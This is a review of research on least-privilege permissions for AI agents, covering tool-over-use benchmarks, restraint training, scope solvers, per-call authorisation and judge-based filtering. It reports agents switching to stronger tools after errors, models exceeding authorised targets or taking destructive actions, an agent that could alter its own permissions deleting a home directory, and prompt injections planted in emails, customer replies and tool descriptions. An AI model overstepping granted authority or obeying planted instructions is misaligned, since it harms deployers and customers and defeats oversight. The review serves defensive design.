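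Privilege labels alone reduced the over-use rate on seven of the eight models, by up to 19.3 percentage points. Labels in the same format that gave each tool's typical response time did not reduce it on any model, so the information about privilege must have caused the reduction. But most of the models still switched to a stronger tool, only later. When asked to publish an article without the labels or the instruction, Qwen3.5-397B tried one weaker tool, got an error and switched to a stronger tool. With labels, it tried all three weaker tools once and then used the same stronger tool. With both the labels and the instruction, it retried the first weaker tool, which worked.

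The share of scenarios that an agent completes without any stronger tool is therefore more informative. The last four columns show this share for six of the models:

| Model | Over-use rate, no help | Completed safely, no help | With labels | With instruction | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6% | 6.4% | 5.0% | 11.0% | 12.7% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 3.9% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 30.7% |
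| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 5.5% | 14.2% | 19.9% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 18.8% | 21.5% | 39.5% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 50.9% | 52.4% | 68.9% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 11.9% | 14.7% | 30.0% | 20.0% |

The instruction helped all six models more than the labels did, and for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 it worked better without the labels. Part of its advantage may be specific to this benchmark. It advises the agent to retry, which always works on ToolPrivBench but may not work during a longer, real outage.

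The labels in this experiment were also better than most deployers could produce, since their numbers distinguished the weaker tools from the stronger ones in every scenario. When the researchers replaced 30% of these numbers with random ones, most of the effect on over-use remained in the two models they tested. Imperfect labels can therefore still reduce over-use, but a model can also follow a wrong label. If the labels come from the tool provider, a careless or dishonest provider could make a dangerous tool look mild.

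### Training for restraint

Ordinary safety training doesn't seem to reduce over-use of authority much. Yang and colleagues trained two small models with AgentAlign, a method that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests, and both became far better at refusing them. On ToolPrivBench, however, one model's over-use rate fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%, and the other's rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. That makes sense, because AgentAlign trains agents to refuse harmful requests, and a request to enroll a student isn't harmful.

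Yang and colleagues then trained models to choose between weaker and stronger tools. The models first saw worked examples, then practised and were scored on each attempt. A model earned 1 point for finishing with only weaker tools and 0.3 for trying all of them before using a stronger one. It lost 1 point if it used a stronger tool sooner. Smaller adjustments discouraged long answers. Qwen3-8B's over-use rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, and its scores on general knowledge and mathematics hardly changed. But the practice tools failed once and then worked, exactly as in the test, so the models may have learned only to retry once rather than to use the least privilege.

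In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) had agents carry out tasks in a sealed environment, where their commands and MCP tool calls actually ran. Software scores each action from 0 to 1 on six kinds of authority: changing data, running code, reaching outside systems, reading secrets, acting broadly and leaving lasting effects. Each task has an allowance for each kind, and the excess is the agent's highest score minus that allowance, or zero if the agent stayed within it. For example, an agent asked to suggest a fix for a bug has no allowance for changing files, so any edit counts as excess, even if it fixes the bug.

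After 1,500 training tasks, the small model Qwen3.5-4B completed 98.48% of its test runs without excess authority, up from 64.36%. Most of that gain came from completing more tasks. Successful runs with excess authority fell from 4.56% to 0.79%, a large relative drop but only about four of the 34 points gained. Tu and Tu trained the model three times from different random starts and reported the best version in detail. On a smaller test, the other two reached only about 86%, against 97.6% for the best.

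The restraint didn't carry over to ToolPrivBench, where the over-use rate was 45.2% before training and 45.0% after. Tu and Tu then continued training on 400 more tasks, half of them modelled on ToolPrivBench, and the rate fell to 38.05%, or 26.65% with an instruction to use less privilege. This is better evidence that a model learns restraint in the situations it practises than that the method generalises, as Tu and Tu conclude. A shop that bought a model "trained for least privilege" to answer support tickets would still need to know whether the training included similar tasks.

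### What a deployer can conclude

Developers have already replaced many of the models in these experiments. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5 as an upgrade to Sonnet 4.6 in June 2026, and OpenAI has gone from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6 Astra. Even the October experiment used Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2.

Some newer results are encouraging. OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that when faced with a difficult or impossible task, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%. Sol ran without its production safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also describes less "excessive access" in realistic workplace tests. *SkillForgeBench* (2026) found that newer models are usually better at following a skill's rules about how to carry out a task.

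Other evidence suggests less restraint. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Astra took malicious actions up to 12% of the time when the permitted scope was ambiguous. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates its alignment risk as "very low", but higher than for earlier Sonnet models. This broad judgement does not measure over-use, but it is a reason not to assume that Sonnet 5 is as restrained as its predecessor. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions.

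OpenAI's 0% and GPT-5.2's score on ToolPrivBench come from different tests, so they don't show how much over-use has fallen, but they do suggest that restraint can change a lot between releases. If the shop's justification relies on the agent not using a permission, the shop should record in it the model and version, the prompt and the tools, and redo the test when any of them changes. The test should include failures, since a model may behave well when everything works but not when the refund service is down. If the model provider upgrades the model automatically, the justification can stop being valid without anyone at the shop noticing.

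Where a mistake could do serious damage, the shop is better off removing the stronger tool or blocking it from outside, where the agent can't change the block. *Evaluating Frontier-Model Agent Skills with Open-Weight Models in a Science Gateway* (2026) reports that the researchers set file permissions from the same user account their agents ran under, so the agents could alter them. During one unattended series of tests, an agent's process emptied the home directory, deleting the testing software and 13 hours of results. The paper recommends enforcing restrictions from outside the agent's own privileges. The researchers reapplied one of their blocks from the machine's administrator account, which the agents could not use.

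## How can a deployer work out which permissions a task needs?

Blocking the agent from outside helps only if the shop knows what to block, and so far it has only a table of six plausible permissions. Someone has to turn "answer customers' tickets" into particular operations and then find the narrowest permissions that cover them. A person could do that by hand for a small shop, but real services have many operations. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) counted 79 methods (operations that outside software can call) in Gmail and 247 in Slack. Researchers have therefore tried to compute the permissions from the agent's plan, from the wording of the task, or from what the agent tries to do at each step.

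### Solving for the smallest set of scopes

MiniScope treats the choice of OAuth scopes as an optimisation problem. Its inputs are the service's public documentation, which shows the methods each scope allows, and the agent's plan, which lists the calls the agent intends to make. The software first arranges the scopes in a hierarchy, placing one scope above another if it allows everything the other does and more. A solver then looks for the set of scopes that covers every call in the plan with the lowest total number of allowed methods, added up scope by scope.

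Suppose the shop's order software offers four scopes:

| Scope | What it allows | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| orders:read | Look up an order, list orders, download invoices, see returns | 4 |
| shipping:read | Track a parcel, list carriers, see delivery slots | 3 |
| helpdesk:read | Look up an order, track a parcel, see returns, read gift messages, see loyalty points | 5 |
| orders:admin | All of the above and eleven methods that change things | 20 |

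A customer asks about a late parcel, and the agent plans to look up the order and track the parcel. The obvious approach is to take the cheapest scope for each call, which gives orders:read and shipping:read, or seven methods in total. The solver considers both calls together. Let O, S, H and A stand for the four scopes, each equal to 1 if the shop grants it and 0 if not. The solver minimises

4O + 3S + 5H + 20A

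subject to O + H + A ≥ 1, because some scope has to allow the order lookup, and S + H + A ≥ 1, because some scope has to allow the tracking. The cheapest solution is helpdesk:read alone, with five methods. This is an integer program, since the shop cannot grant half a scope. Real services have the same kind of overlap. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 methods have more than one route through the hierarchy, so choosing a scope for each call separately can give the wrong answer. Two sets can also tie, and then the cost gives no reason to prefer either.

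If the agent already holds some permissions, MiniScope keeps them and looks for the smallest addition, so the result can depend on the order of the tickets. If an earlier ticket needed only an order lookup, the agent already has orders:read, and MiniScope adds shipping:read for the late parcel. The agent ends up with seven methods when five would have been enough. A shop that lets permissions build up this way should sometimes recalculate the whole set from scratch.

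Zhu and colleagues also used the solver to check the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services. They compared the permissions each connector requested with those its advertised tools needed, and found excess permissions in six cases. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested access to 50 methods when its tools needed 32. The extra access allowed it to change and delete emails, although the interface offered only reading. This comparison comes much closer to measuring over-granting than a code scan does, because it includes an estimate of what the tools need.

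### What the solver takes for granted

Counting a scope's methods is a crude way to measure its danger. If one of the five methods in helpdesk:read showed customers' saved card details, the scope would still have a weight of 5 and the solver would still choose it. Zhu and colleagues' system lets a deployer use other weights, but then someone has to decide how much worse it is to expose card details than gift messages.

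The count also doesn't measure how much data each method can reach. In Google Calendar, the scope for reading public events allows more methods than the scope for reading all events. MiniScope therefore ranks the public scope as broader, although most people would rather let an agent see only their public events.

This affects the comparison between the solver and language models, because a model that chose the public calendar scope out of caution could count as over-privileged. Zhu and colleagues gave five models the same documentation and plans and told them to follow least privilege. The three proprietary models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, matched the solver's answer 70–83% of the time, and the two open models matched it only 20–34% of the time. Some errors were clearer, since the models sometimes chose scopes that didn't cover the plan at all. Newer models would probably do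 better, but there is little reason to use one for this step when the solver is exact and adds only 1–6% to the running time.

A more serious problem is that the solver starts from the agent's plan. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, a user asks the agent to reply to an email about an event, and the email contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. The agent adds the deletion to its plan. The solver correctly calculates that the new plan needs full access to Gmail, and the user has to notice that something is wrong. If the planted instruction needs only permissions the agent already has, nobody gets a warning. The solver finds the permissions a plan needs, and these may be more than the task needs, as Zhou and Zhang's example of the report-writing assistant showed.

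### Why models grant too much and too little at once

To avoid relying on the agent's plan, a deployer could describe the task to a language model and ask which permissions the task needs. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tests this with AuthBench, a benchmark of 120 realistic command-line tasks for an agent. The model receives the instruction and a description of the computer, and writes a policy that lists which files the agent may read, write or execute. People reviewed the correct permissions for each task. Software then checks whether an agent under the model's policy can finish the task, and whether an attack on the agent succeeds.

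The models often left out permissions that the work required and, in the same policy, granted permissions that it didn't. Suppose the shop asks for a policy that lets an agent run the weekly refund report. The agent has to read the ticket export, run the report script and write the result, but the script also loads a file of exchange rates that nobody mentioned. A model might leave out that file and yet allow the agent to read the whole payments folder, because refunds sound related to payments. Making the policy stricter or more generous overall won't correct this, because the model is wrong about what the job involves. A stricter policy would remove the payments folder, but the report would still fail without the exchange rates. A more generous one might add the exchange rates, along with other permissions the report doesn't need.

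Giving the models more time to reason didn't solve the problem either. Yan and colleagues found that each model then made its own kind of mistake more consistently, with one writing policies that were too broad and another writing policies that were too restrictive to work.

Their remedy is to split the job into two steps. The model first simulates the task step by step and lists everything the agent might access. It then checks whether each entry has a basis in the task and whether it exposes something sensitive. This helps because the two steps require different kinds of reasoning. The model has to simulate the script running to find the exchange-rate file, but it only has to check that no step uses the payments folder to reject it. Splitting the work raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that tended to grant too little access, and it reduced successful attacks for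 every model they tested. However, if the first step misses the exchange rates, the second won't find them, because it only examines entries already on the list.

Training can also make a model's grants narrower. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) describes a model trained to assign files and tools to its helper agents. In one case about a disputed boundary, the original model gave the helper that studied satellite images the entire image folder and three tools. The trained model gave it three files and one tool, and the work still succeeded. The researchers picked this single case to illustrate the method, but it shows how much narrower a grant can be when it lists files instead of folders.

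### Predicting permissions when work is assigned

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tests a less resource-intensive way to do this for office work. A small language model, RoBERTa-large, reads each incoming task and predicts which of fifteen permissions the agent will need, such as reading a database or emailing someone outside the company. The agent receives credentials for only those permissions. Noyan trained the model on 500 labelled tasks from an invented company with six departments and tested it on 100 more. Training took about fourteen minutes on one graphics processor.

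The model gives a confidence for each permission, and the deployer sets the threshold that confidence must reach for the agent to receive the permission. Noyan tried six thresholds on RoBERTa-large and on Claude Haiku 4.5, which was given six examples instead of being trained. The table shows how many tasks got every permission they needed and the average excess per task. Each unneeded permission adds 1 to 3 points to the excess, depending on its risk.

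| Setting | RoBERTa: tasks covered | RoBERTa: excess | Haiku: tasks covered | Haiku: excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest | 73% | 0.42 | 78% | 0.67 |
| Recommended | 79% | 0.53 | 86% | 0.91 |
| Loosest | 84% | 0.97 | 90% | 2.88 |

The table supports Yan and colleagues' conclusion. Going from the strictest setting to the loosest more than doubled RoBERTa's excess. At the loosest setting, RoBERTa granted at least one unneeded permission on 41% of tasks, yet 16% of tasks still lacked a permission they needed.

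Some unneeded grants result from how the permissions are defined. Permission to read a database made up a quarter of RoBERTa's unneeded grants at the recommended setting. Noyan argues that this permission is too coarse, since it covers both harmless and sensitive data, and a better classifier can't fix that.

Noyan also compared this with granting by role, where an agent gets everything its department might need. All fifteen permissions together carry 31 risk points. The department's limits removed 27.9% of those points on average, and adding the classifier raised the reduction to 84.4%. About 4.85 points remained per task, of which about half a point was unneeded. Most of the authority left under role limits alone was therefore unnecessary for the task.

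The 84.4% of risk removed includes permissions that were wrongly withheld, so it has to be read alongside the failures. The classifier alone reached 84.2%, and the department's limits added the last 0.2 points by removing permissions that two tasks needed. The test was also fairly easy, because the training and test tasks came from the same six departments, a language model generated them, and none contained an attack. Noyan acknowledges that the classifier will grant too much if someone tampers with the task description.

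### Authorising one operation

Under Noyan's system, an agent that needs to issue one refund still gets permission to issue refunds in general. In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) present a stricter system, PAuth, which authorises only the particular operations that a request implies. They argue that narrower OAuth scopes cannot do this, because the right amount or recipient may be unknown until the agent has looked something up.

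Suppose a member of the shop's staff gives the agent the task "If order 4471 was charged twice, refund the second charge." PAuth would handle it like this:

1. The staff member signs the text, and the agent's software sends it to the order system and the payment service.
2. At each service, a language model translates the text into a short program in a restricted form of Python. It sees the task and the available tools, but not the customer's messages.
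3. Ordinary software extracts the call that the service should expect, which Sharma and colleagues call a slice. For the payment service, this is a refund on order 4471 for the amount of the second charge, on condition that there were two charges.
4. The order system returns the charges with a signature that proves where they came from.
5. The payment service checks the signature and the condition, and works out the amount for itself. If the second charge was £18, a refund of £18 goes through. For a refund of £19, the service asks a person.

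Only the second step depends on a language model. If the program doesn't fit the restricted form after two more attempts, PAuth authorises nothing and every call needs a person's approval.

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on their own benchmark of 100 tasks, most of them based on AgentDojo, a widely used test of how agents handle planted instructions. They named it AuthBench, but it is unrelated to the AuthBench that Yan and colleagues built. Sharma's team also created 634 calls that departed from the tasks, for instance by changing a recipient or skipping a condition. PAuth stopped all 634 and referred them to the user. With the original wording, only 71 of the 100 tasks ran without interruption. The other 29 left something out or pointed to information elsewhere, such as "update my rent payment" with no amount. After the researchers rewrote those, all 100 ran without interruption.

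So the perfect score partly reflects the care people took over the wording. In practice, Sharma and colleagues expect the agent to fill in missing details and show the user the revised text for approval. But those details may come from a file that an attacker wrote, and the user would then have to notice the wrong account number. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a review of the field, makes the related criticism that a manipulated request can produce a slice broader than the user meant.

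The support agent would also have trouble with PAuth because its requests come from strangers. If the shop treated the customer's ticket as the task, a customer who wrote "refund me £500" would have authorised the refund. Staff, or software the shop trusts, would first have to turn each complaint into a task. PAuth also cannot predict text that a language model composes, so a person would apparently have to approve every reply. Finally, the published rules specify the tool, its inputs and its conditions, but not how many times the call may happen, so the payment service should refuse to refund the same charge twice.

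The approach makes most sense for operations with a few exact inputs, such as refunds and address changes. The shop could apply it to these by putting a trusted program between the agent and the payment service, even if the service doesn't support PAuth.

### Filtering tools at each step

PAuth needs a precise task at the start, which many tickets don't provide. *AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) instead repeats the permission decision each time the agent tries to use a tool.

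Before an agent runs, AgenTRIM makes an inventory of its tools. Software searches the agent's code for them, and a language model writes requests that should trigger each one. The system runs these requests in a controlled setting, keeps the tools that respond, and writes new descriptions based on what they did. By default, it labels a tool high-risk if it makes lasting changes and low-risk if it only reads. The inventory missed 0.3% of tools across 500 test agents. But when the researchers hid five of an agent's twenty tools from the code search, a further search recovered only about a fifth of the missing ones unless it had a checklist to work from. AgenTRIM also looks for tools rather than stray credentials, so it would not have listed the token that PocketOS's agent found.

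At each step of the task, the agent proposes one or more tool calls. If all of them are low-risk, the agent can use any low-risk tool. If all are high-risk, it can use only the tools it proposed. If the proposal mixes the two, the high-risk calls have to wait. A second language model, which Betser and colleagues call the judge, then decides whether each high-risk call fits the task. The judge is given a short summary of progress but not the agent's reasoning.

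For high-risk tools, the rule grants the agent exactly what it requests, so only the judge can stop a harmful call that the agent proposes on its own. AgenTRIM is therefore closer to asking a model for permissions than its fixed rule suggests, although the model answers a much narrower question than in Yan and colleagues' test.

In AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent, attacks of one common type succeeded 24.3% of the time without protection and 2.3% with AgenTRIM. Although AgenTRIM restricts the agent, it also raised the share of ordinary tasks completed from 71.1% to 77.1%, probably because of the progress summaries. GPT-4o often got stuck calling the same tool repeatedly, and Betser and colleagues found that performance dropped without the summaries. Tasks took about 1.8 times as long with AgenTRIM and cost twice as much.

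Most of the remaining successes came from one attack, which told the agent to visit a website. It worked about half the time because AgenTRIM classifies opening a web page as reading, even though a web address can carry information out of the company. The default labels would cause a similar problem for the shop, because the support agent could open any customer's record while handling any ticket. The shop can relabel the tool as high-risk, but this won't work for every tool. When Betser and colleagues labelled every tool high-risk, their agent completed far fewer tasks.

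AgenTRIM also tests attacks hidden in tool descriptions, and its rewritten descriptions stopped the ones that tried to trigger other tools. Similar attacks may be a problem for PAuth, because the model that translates the task reads specifications from every connected service, and a dishonest provider could try to put instructions in them.

Other researchers try to rely less on a single judgement. In *MetaPermit* (2026), a language model answers five questions about a proposed tool call, including whether the tool is necessary and whether its inputs match the user's goal. Fixed rules then turn the answers into a decision, so a person reviewing a refusal can see which answer caused it. The five questions come from AgentDojo's tasks, so a shop might need others. In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026), a dangerous tool stays hidden until there is trusted evidence that the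 agent may use it. For example, the support agent might not see the refund tool until the order system has confirmed a double charge.

### Role, task or step

These methods differ partly in how long the agent keeps a permission. The table shows the support agent handling a complaint about a double charge.

| What the agent is doing | Granted by role | Granted by task | Granted by step |
|---|---|---|---|
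| Reading the complaint | All six permissions | Read tickets, read orders, issue refunds, send email | Read tickets |
| Checking the charges | All six | The same four | Read orders |
| Returning the money | All six | The same four | Issue refunds |
| Replying to the customer | All six | The same four | Send email |

Granting by role is the easiest to justify in writing, because the list of permissions stays the same and a manager can review it before the agent starts. But it leaves "edit customer accounts" available on a ticket unrelated to accounts. Granting by task removes that permission, but the agent can still issue refunds after it has dealt with the double charge. If the agent then reads a reply from the customer, an instruction planted in that reply could lead it to issue another refund. *Lingering Authority* (2026) describes the same problem for coding agents, which may need a file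 for one part of a job and keep access to it until the whole job ends.

Granting permissions at each step closes that gap but requires many more decisions. If a ticket takes eight steps and the system wrongly refuses a needed permission 2% of the time at each, about 15% of tickets will run into at least one such refusal. AgenTRIM's results suggest that an agent can sometimes recover by trying again. Because nobody can approve the individual grants beforehand, the shop has to justify the procedure that makes them, including the model it uses as a judge.

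The shop can combine methods. A role limit is useful as an outer boundary because a deceived classifier could grant many more permissions than it otherwise would. The limit added almost nothing in Noyan's test, but all the tasks there were honest. Within that boundary, the shop could grant read permissions by task and decide on each refund separately. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends limiting a call's inputs and the data it returns, as well as the choice of tool. Without a limit on returned data, the support agent might look up an order when it needs to and still receive card details it has no use for.

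According to the same review, the field has no agreed way to judge these methods, and researchers should measure wrongful refusals, delays and the burden on users as well as how well a method stops attacks. Before running the experiments, Noyan required that fewer than 10% of tasks lack a needed permission and that at least 90% of the permissions granted, averaged across the fifteen types, be correct. No setting of either model met both conditions. The closest attempt used a fixed list to decide when the agent could email outsiders, which raised precision to 94%, but 18% of tasks still lacked a needed permission. The shop could likewise set its own limits before trying a method on old tickets, and it may tolerate more refusals for refunds than for questions about late parcels.

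## What if several different minimal grants would do?

MiniScope's solver chose helpdesk:read for the late parcel because it allows five methods, while orders:read and shipping:read together allow seven. Counting methods can make one grant look like the obvious minimum when the two differ in kind. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, looked for such cases in Google's and Microsoft's published tables of which permissions allow which operations. There was no single smallest grant for about 30% of the tasks built from Microsoft's tables and 3% of those built from Google's.

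### When one grant is smaller than another

Xu's definition of "smaller" doesn't involve counting. If M(s) is the set of operations that scope s allows, then s is no larger than t when t allows everything that s does:

s ≤ t exactly when M(s) ⊆ M(t)

A grant can contain several scopes, so Xu compares grants by everything their scopes allow together, which Xu calls the grant's footprint. Three definitions follow:

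- A grant is sufficient for a task if its footprint includes every operation in the task.
- A sufficient grant is minimal if no other sufficient grant has a footprint strictly inside its own.
- Two grants are incomparable if neither footprint contains the other.

For the late parcel, the agent has to look up the order and track the parcel. Three of the grants that would let it do so are:

| Grant | What else it allows | Minimal? |
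|---|---|---|
| helpdesk:read | See returns, gift messages and loyalty points | Yes |
| orders:read and shipping:read | See returns, list orders, download invoices, list carriers, see delivery slots | Yes |
| orders:admin | All of the above and eleven methods that change things | No |

Neither of the two minimal grants is narrower than the other. With helpdesk:read, the agent can read gift messages but not invoices, and with the other grant it can download invoices but not read gift messages. The shop has to decide which kind of access worries it more.

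This also weakens the claim of necessity. The agent can't finish the task if the shop removes any scope from either minimal grant, so every permission in both is necessary in that sense. The same is true of orders:admin, since an agent that loses its only scope can do nothing. So showing that the agent needs everything in its grant doesn't show that the shop chose a minimal grant, let alone the right one.

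### Two ways into BigQuery

Xu's main example comes from BigQuery, Google's service for storing and analysing large datasets. An agent has to read basic information about BigQuery projects, and Xu finds two minimal grants, each a single scope:

| | bigquery | cloud-platform.read-only |
|---|---|---|
| Methods allowed | 286 | 565 |
| Methods that change state | 144 | 61 |
| Services reached | 10 | 27 |

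If the deployer mainly fears that the agent will delete or corrupt something, cloud-platform.read-only is the smaller grant because it gives the agent less power to alter stored data or settings. If the deployer fears that the agent will leak confidential data, bigquery looks smaller because it reaches fewer services. A shop that keeps sales figures in BigQuery and customers' documents elsewhere in Google's cloud might choose bigquery, preferring to risk the sales figures rather than the documents.

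It is odd that a read-only scope allows 61 methods counted as changing state, but a few of them may only read data. Xu classified methods mainly by the type of web request they use, and Google uses the same type for some calls that only read. Xu tried to exclude such calls, and counting them differently hardly changed the study's overall results.

A bigger problem with the example is that there may be a better option. Google's *Method* page for listing BigQuery projects gives four scopes, any one of which is enough, and Google lists the same four for finding a project's service account. One of the four, bigquery.readonly, isn't in Xu's pair. If it allows only things that both scopes in the pair allow, it is the single smallest grant, and there is no need to choose between the two. An older list of scopes from Google doesn't include bigquery.readonly under BigQuery, so the table Xu used may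 have left it out too. The example still shows how two grants can be incomparable, but a deployer who faces such a choice should first check the current documentation for a third option.

### How often there is no single minimum

Microsoft Graph is the interface through which apps reach a company's Microsoft 365 data and user accounts. Xu compared its permissions by the endpoints they open up, which are addresses that each accept a particular kind of request. There was no unique minimum for 29.8% of tasks when an app acts for someone signed in with a work account, and for 30.7% when it acts without a signed-in user. For personal accounts the figure was 33.3%, but that is only eight of 24 tasks. On Google, only 3.2% of 2,822 tasks had no unique minimum, which Xu attributes to Google's finer scopes.

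Xu generated these tasks from the tables rather than observing them in deployed agents, so the rates don't predict how often the shop's agent will face such a choice. A Google task consists of all the methods for one type of resource, and a Graph task is a group of endpoints with similar addresses. For Google, Xu also drew sets of two, three and five methods at random and got rates between 3.4% and 4.0%, so how the tasks are built doesn't seem to matter much there. Xu reports no such check for Graph, where the rate is much higher. Many of the Graph tasks also involve the same few overlapping permissions. The 147 work-account tasks without a unique minimum share 51 sets of competing grants.

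A low rate isn't always a good sign. If the shop's payment service offers only one token, which allows everything, every task has exactly one minimal grant, and that grant is far too broad.

The choice can matter a lot when it does arise. An agent can edit a message in a Microsoft Teams channel with a minimal grant that reaches 6 operations or with one that reaches 265. For managing projects in Firebase, Google's platform for app developers, the figures are 248 and 12,247. These are extreme cases. In the typical Google case, the widest minimal grant reaches about twice as many operations as the narrowest.

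### Microsoft's privilege levels

Microsoft gives almost every Graph permission a privilege level from 1 to 4, but these levels often can't decide between minimal grants. In the two modes with enough data, incomparable minimal grants had the same level 67.4% and 74.4% of the time. About 61% of pairs in which one grant is plainly larger than the other also had the same level. The main problem is therefore that four levels are too few to separate 919 permissions, whether or not they are comparable.

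In Xu's most striking case, an app needs to list and create records that allow one application to use another on people's behalf. Directory.ReadWrite.All reaches 355 endpoints and DelegatedPermissionGrant.ReadWrite.All reaches 11, but both are at level 4. The narrower permission also covers something the broader one doesn't, so neither contains the other.

According to Microsoft's documentation, either permission lets the app create a record that authorises an application to impersonate every user in the organisation. Microsoft also warns that permissions granted by a program take effect immediately, without review. The task itself therefore includes the most dangerous operation, so the scale may be right to put any permission that allows it at level 4. The broader permission still adds hundreds of other ways to do damage. Microsoft's documentation marks the narrower one as "least privileged"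 for creating these records, so a deployer who looked it up would learn which one to grant, which the level alone doesn't show. Xu deliberately left such recommendations out of the analysis to study what the tables themselves imply.

### Four measures of risk

Xu then scored the competing grants on four measures: how many operations they allow, how many of those change state, how many services they reach, and whether they reach any administrative functions. At least two of the measures ranked the grants in opposite orders in 28.7% of the 150 incomparable pairs on Google. On Graph this happened in 23.4% of pairs for work accounts and 15.7% for apps acting alone.

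The measures don't conflict for 107 of the 150 Google pairs, because one grant is smaller on at least one measure and no larger on the others. A deployer who thinks these four measures cover the relevant risks has a good reason to choose that grant, even though the two grants are incomparable in Xu's sense.

But the four measures can leave out the most important risk. In one Microsoft Graph task, an app has to manage the registrations of other applications. It can use Application.ReadWrite.All, which reaches 243 endpoints, 153 of which change state, or it can combine AppRegistration.Create with Directory.Read.All, which together reach 297 endpoints, only 20 of which change state. Microsoft warns that Application.ReadWrite.All also allows an app to act as other applications and use their privileges, which a deployer would want to know before comparing endpoint counts.

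Like MiniScope's count of methods, the measures barely account for which records an operation can affect. Microsoft offers a variant, Application.ReadWrite.OwnedBy, that allows the same operations as Application.ReadWrite.All but only on applications that the app owns. The variant is clearly safer, but comparing operations can't show this.

### Which grants models choose

If an agent requests its own permissions, the model makes this choice, perhaps without anyone noticing. Xu tested six frontier models, each from a different company, on 285 Graph tasks. Each model saw a mixture of minimal and larger grants and had to pick the one that gave the least additional authority. Across 1,708 decisions, the models chose:

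| What the model chose | Share of decisions |
|---|---|
| A minimal grant | 99.0% |
| The grant with the fewest operations | 74.1% |
| A grant that was smallest on all four measures | 66.7% |
| A grant that another option matched or beat on every measure | 22.1% |

The 99.0% would be a near-perfect score on a test of over-granting, but it may have been easy to get. Xu made some of the larger grants by adding one permission to a minimal grant, so a model can spot the extra permission without knowing what it does.

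When the measures conflict, there may be no grant that is smallest on all four, and Xu doesn't report how often the mixed lists contained one, so the 66.7% doesn't mean that the models were wrong a third of the time. The 22.1% is better evidence of poor choices. In those cases another grant on the list was no worse on any measure and better on at least one, so no weighting of the four could favour the model's choice. The models may have been responding to some other risk, but it is hard to believe this explains hundreds of decisions.

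FORTIS and ToolPrivBench would not detect such choices, because their designers made sure that the lower-privilege option was clear. In a separate test where every option was minimal, the models picked the narrowest 54.6% of the time when they saw only the permissions' names, and 79.9% of the time when Xu also told them how many operations each grant allowed. Better information helps, but it also steers the model towards whichever measure the deployer shows.

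The models weren't fully consistent either. When Xu repeated choices five times with some randomness in the models' answers, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 73.7% of cases. A shop that lets its agent choose between incomparable grants might therefore grant different permissions for two identical tickets.

### More than one plan

Xu kept the task's operations fixed, so the incomparable grants came entirely from how the vendors had divided their permissions. If the agent can do the job in more than one way, there are more alternative grants. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) describes an agent that at first can complete its task only by reading a stored credential. After the agent changes, its only workable plan is to call a remote service. Neither plan's permissions include the other's, so a justification written for the original plan doesn't cover the new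 one.

Zhou and Zhang suggest comparing only plans that would do the job well enough. If one plan exposes sensitive local files and another sends data to an outside company, they recommend reporting both with their trade-offs, since neither is better under every policy.

Acquiring permissions one step at a time is a separate problem from changing plans, and it caused less trouble in Xu's tests. On 23,448 artificial Google workflows, taking the narrowest permission at each step led to a minimum set for the whole workflow at least 98.8% of the time. Permissions may therefore rarely build up on Google as they did in the late-parcel example, where an earlier ticket had already given the agent orders:read. But each workflow stayed within one Google service, while the support agent works across several.

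### What least privilege leaves undecided

As Xu notes, Schneider argued in *Least Privilege and More* (2003) that the minimal grant can't be computed in general. One reason is that a general method would have to work out what any program might do, and no algorithm can do that for every program. Xu could calculate minimal grants exactly because each task was a short, fixed list of operations. "Answer customers' tickets" isn't such a list, so the shop can't expect software to prove that it has found the minimum for the agent's whole job. Even when someone has listed the operations for one ticket, there may be several minimal grants.

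The vendors' rules don't settle which minimal grant to choose. Google's *Sensitive scope verification* guidance requires apps to request "the narrowest scope necessary", and Microsoft asks developers to request "the least privileged permissions", but developers can follow these rules only if they can tell which permission that is. When several scopes overlap, Google does advise preferring one that it doesn't class as sensitive. That is a reasonable default, but Google's idea of sensitive data may differ from the shop's.

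Sometimes the deployer can avoid the choice. The operations that two sufficient grants share are also enough for the task, so a permission for only those operations would be smaller than either grant. For the late parcel, that permission would cover looking up an order, tracking a parcel and seeing returns. Xu recommends that vendors add such intermediate permissions. If the provider of the order software won't, the shop could put a small program in front of the software that passes on only requests to look up orders and track parcels.

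Otherwise, "we followed least privilege" doesn't justify the grant, because the shop could say the same about a grant it rejected. The shop has to say which alternatives it considered and which risk decided its choice. If it grants helpdesk:read, for example, it might explain that a stranger who misled the agent could do more harm with customers' invoices than with their gift messages. A shop that sells engagement rings might reasonably decide the opposite.

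## Which permissions become dangerous when granted together?

Co-grant risk is the harm that several permissions make possible together, even though each is acceptable alone. For example, a shop may have good reasons to give its agent helpdesk:read instead of a grant that exposes invoices, but it may have judged that permission without considering that the same agent also reads tickets from strangers and sends email. A deployer can check for co-grant risk before the agent handles its first ticket.

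### Separation of duty

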